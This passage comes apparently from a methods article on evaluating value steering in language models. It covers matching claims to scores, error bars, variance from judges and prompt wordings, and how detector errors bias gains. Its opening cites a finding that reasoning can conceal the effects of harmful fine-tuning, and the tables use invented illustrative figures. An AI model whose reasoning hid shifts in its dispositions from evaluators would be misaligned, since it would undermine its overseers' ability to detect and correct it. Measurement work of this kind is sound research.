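Step-by-step reasoning may also affect the choices. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice and varied how much of it was harmful. With reasoning off, the model's answers changed steadily as the harmful share grew, but with reasoning on, they changed noticeably only when 90 per cent of the advice was harmful. Kaplan studied fine-tuning, but reasoning could also hide the effects of steering, so choices are worth testing with reasoning both on and off.

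### Matching claims to scores

In the table below, v is the steered value and w is another value. The last column shows which of the invented results would support each claim if that claim's assumption held.

| Claim | Score that supports it | Assumption | Supported for power by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expresses more of v | Raw gain, minus the effect of random vectors | The detector makes the same errors with and without steering | Control, X and Y |
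| Expresses more of v than general value-laden language explains | Raw gain minus the control's gain | The control causes the same general rise as the steering | X and Y |
| Gives v more weight relative to the other values | Contrast or centered gain | All values have the same unit, and a general rise adds equally to each | X and Y |
| Ranks v higher | Change in v's position in the order | The detector is equally sensitive to all the values | Y |
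| Gives up w for v | More choices of v over w when they conflict | The options differ only in the values they serve, and their letters and order don't matter | Neither, without choice data |

The fall in universalism from 6 to 4 under Y isn't enough to support the claim about giving up one value for another, because a reply has limited room and the model may have dropped a remark about universalism only to make space for power. A model can also give up universalism for power without a fall in the raw universalism score. Under X that score rises to 7, yet by the earlier conversion the model would choose power in 15 more of every 100 conflicts between the two. It could express more support for universalism in its replies while favouring it less often in its recommendations.

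### Uncertainty when errors are shared

The four scores come from the same questions, prompts and judge, so their errors are related. A simple way to allow for this is to calculate the change in contrast separately for each question and then average over the questions. The standard error for paired differences that Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends for comparing two models works here too:

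standard error = standard deviation of the question-level changes / √(number of questions)

Shared errors can make the contrast more precise than the raw gain. Suppose the standard error is 0.30 for the gain in power and 0.25 for the average gain in the other values. If a reply that happens to be long raises all the scores, these errors might correlate at 0.8. The standard error of the contrast is then

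√(0.30² + 0.25² − 2 × 0.8 × 0.30 × 0.25) = 0.18

Treating the errors as independent would give a standard error of 0.39, about twice as large. A detector that confuses values pushes the errors toward a negative correlation, because a remark it wrongly credits to achievement may be one it should have credited to power. With a correlation of −0.4, the standard error would be 0.46.

Several wordings of one question don't count as separate questions. Kaplan wrote six paraphrases of each question in two of his tests and estimated uncertainty by resampling whole questions with all their paraphrases. Miller found that accounting for related questions tripled the standard error on one reading test. For value scores, each resample should keep a question's replies together across all conditions and values. Researchers can then recalculate every score and rank in the table for each resample. Power's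 tie for first place under Y would break in most resamples, so it is better to report how often power comes first.

More questions don't reduce the error from using a single judge or a few prompt wordings. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that differences between judges accounted for 44 per cent of the variance in the average score on a safety benchmark. In his safety and ideology tests, the usual standard errors were 53 to 70 per cent smaller than the corrected ones. A simplified version of his formula for the contrast is

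variance = q² / questions + p² / prompt wordings + j² / judges

Here q, p and j are the standard deviations of the change in contrast across questions, prompt wordings and judges, respectively. The table uses invented values of 2 for q, 0.4 for p and 0.3 for j.

| Design | Standard error | 95% interval for method X |
|---|---|---|
| 400 questions, ignoring prompts and judges | 0.10 | 1.5 to 1.9 |
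| 400 questions, 4 wordings, 1 judge | 0.37 | 0.9 to 2.4 |
| 1,600 questions, 4 wordings, 1 judge | 0.36 | 1.0 to 2.4 |
| 400 questions, 4 wordings, 3 judges | 0.28 | 1.1 to 2.2 |

Adding two judges helps far more than adding 1,200 questions. The balance will differ between studies, and Kaplan found that most of the noise in his results came from the model rather than the judge. A judge's bias cancels if it is the same with and without steering, so j should measure how much judges disagree about the change in score rather than the scores themselves.

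Researchers can check their error bars by comparing two independent sets of unsteered replies, as Kaplan did. The gains should be close to zero, and their spread shows how large a gain can arise by chance. Researchers who claim that steering did not change universalism should also report the largest change that their data can't rule out. Xu and Sun's margin of 0.083 let them conclude that any difference between their vectors was small. A non-significant difference alone would not have shown this.

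Detector errors can also bias a gain, and resampling doesn't reveal this. If a detector reports only whether a value is present,

observed change = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true change

Sensitivity is the share of texts expressing the value that the detector finds, and specificity here is the share of other texts it correctly rejects. Suppose both are 0.9 for power and 0.7 for universalism, and steering raises the share of replies expressing each value by 10 percentage points. The measured rises will be 8 points for power and 4 for universalism, so power will seem to rise more even though both rose equally. A generic-values control that caused the same rise in both values would show the same false difference.

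Detectors also mislabel one value as another, often in one direction only. In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) had 20 language models name the main value in each of 1,000 short Russian texts. The models labelled 48 per cent of the universalism texts correctly and 30 per cent as benevolence, but they labelled only 3 per cent of the benevolence texts as universalism. If steering removed ten universalism texts, a detector with these error rates would count about five fewer texts for universalism and three fewer for benevolence. Such errors could cause part of the fall in benevolence under method Y, and that part would look like the related change that Schwartz's theory predicts for neighbouring values.

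These confusions varied greatly between models, and one model mislabelled universalism as benevolence 80 per cent of the time. Researchers therefore need to measure how often their own detector confuses values, by having people label a sample of replies from every condition. They can then correct the scores and resample the labelled replies along with the questions, so that the error bars include the uncertainty of the correction.
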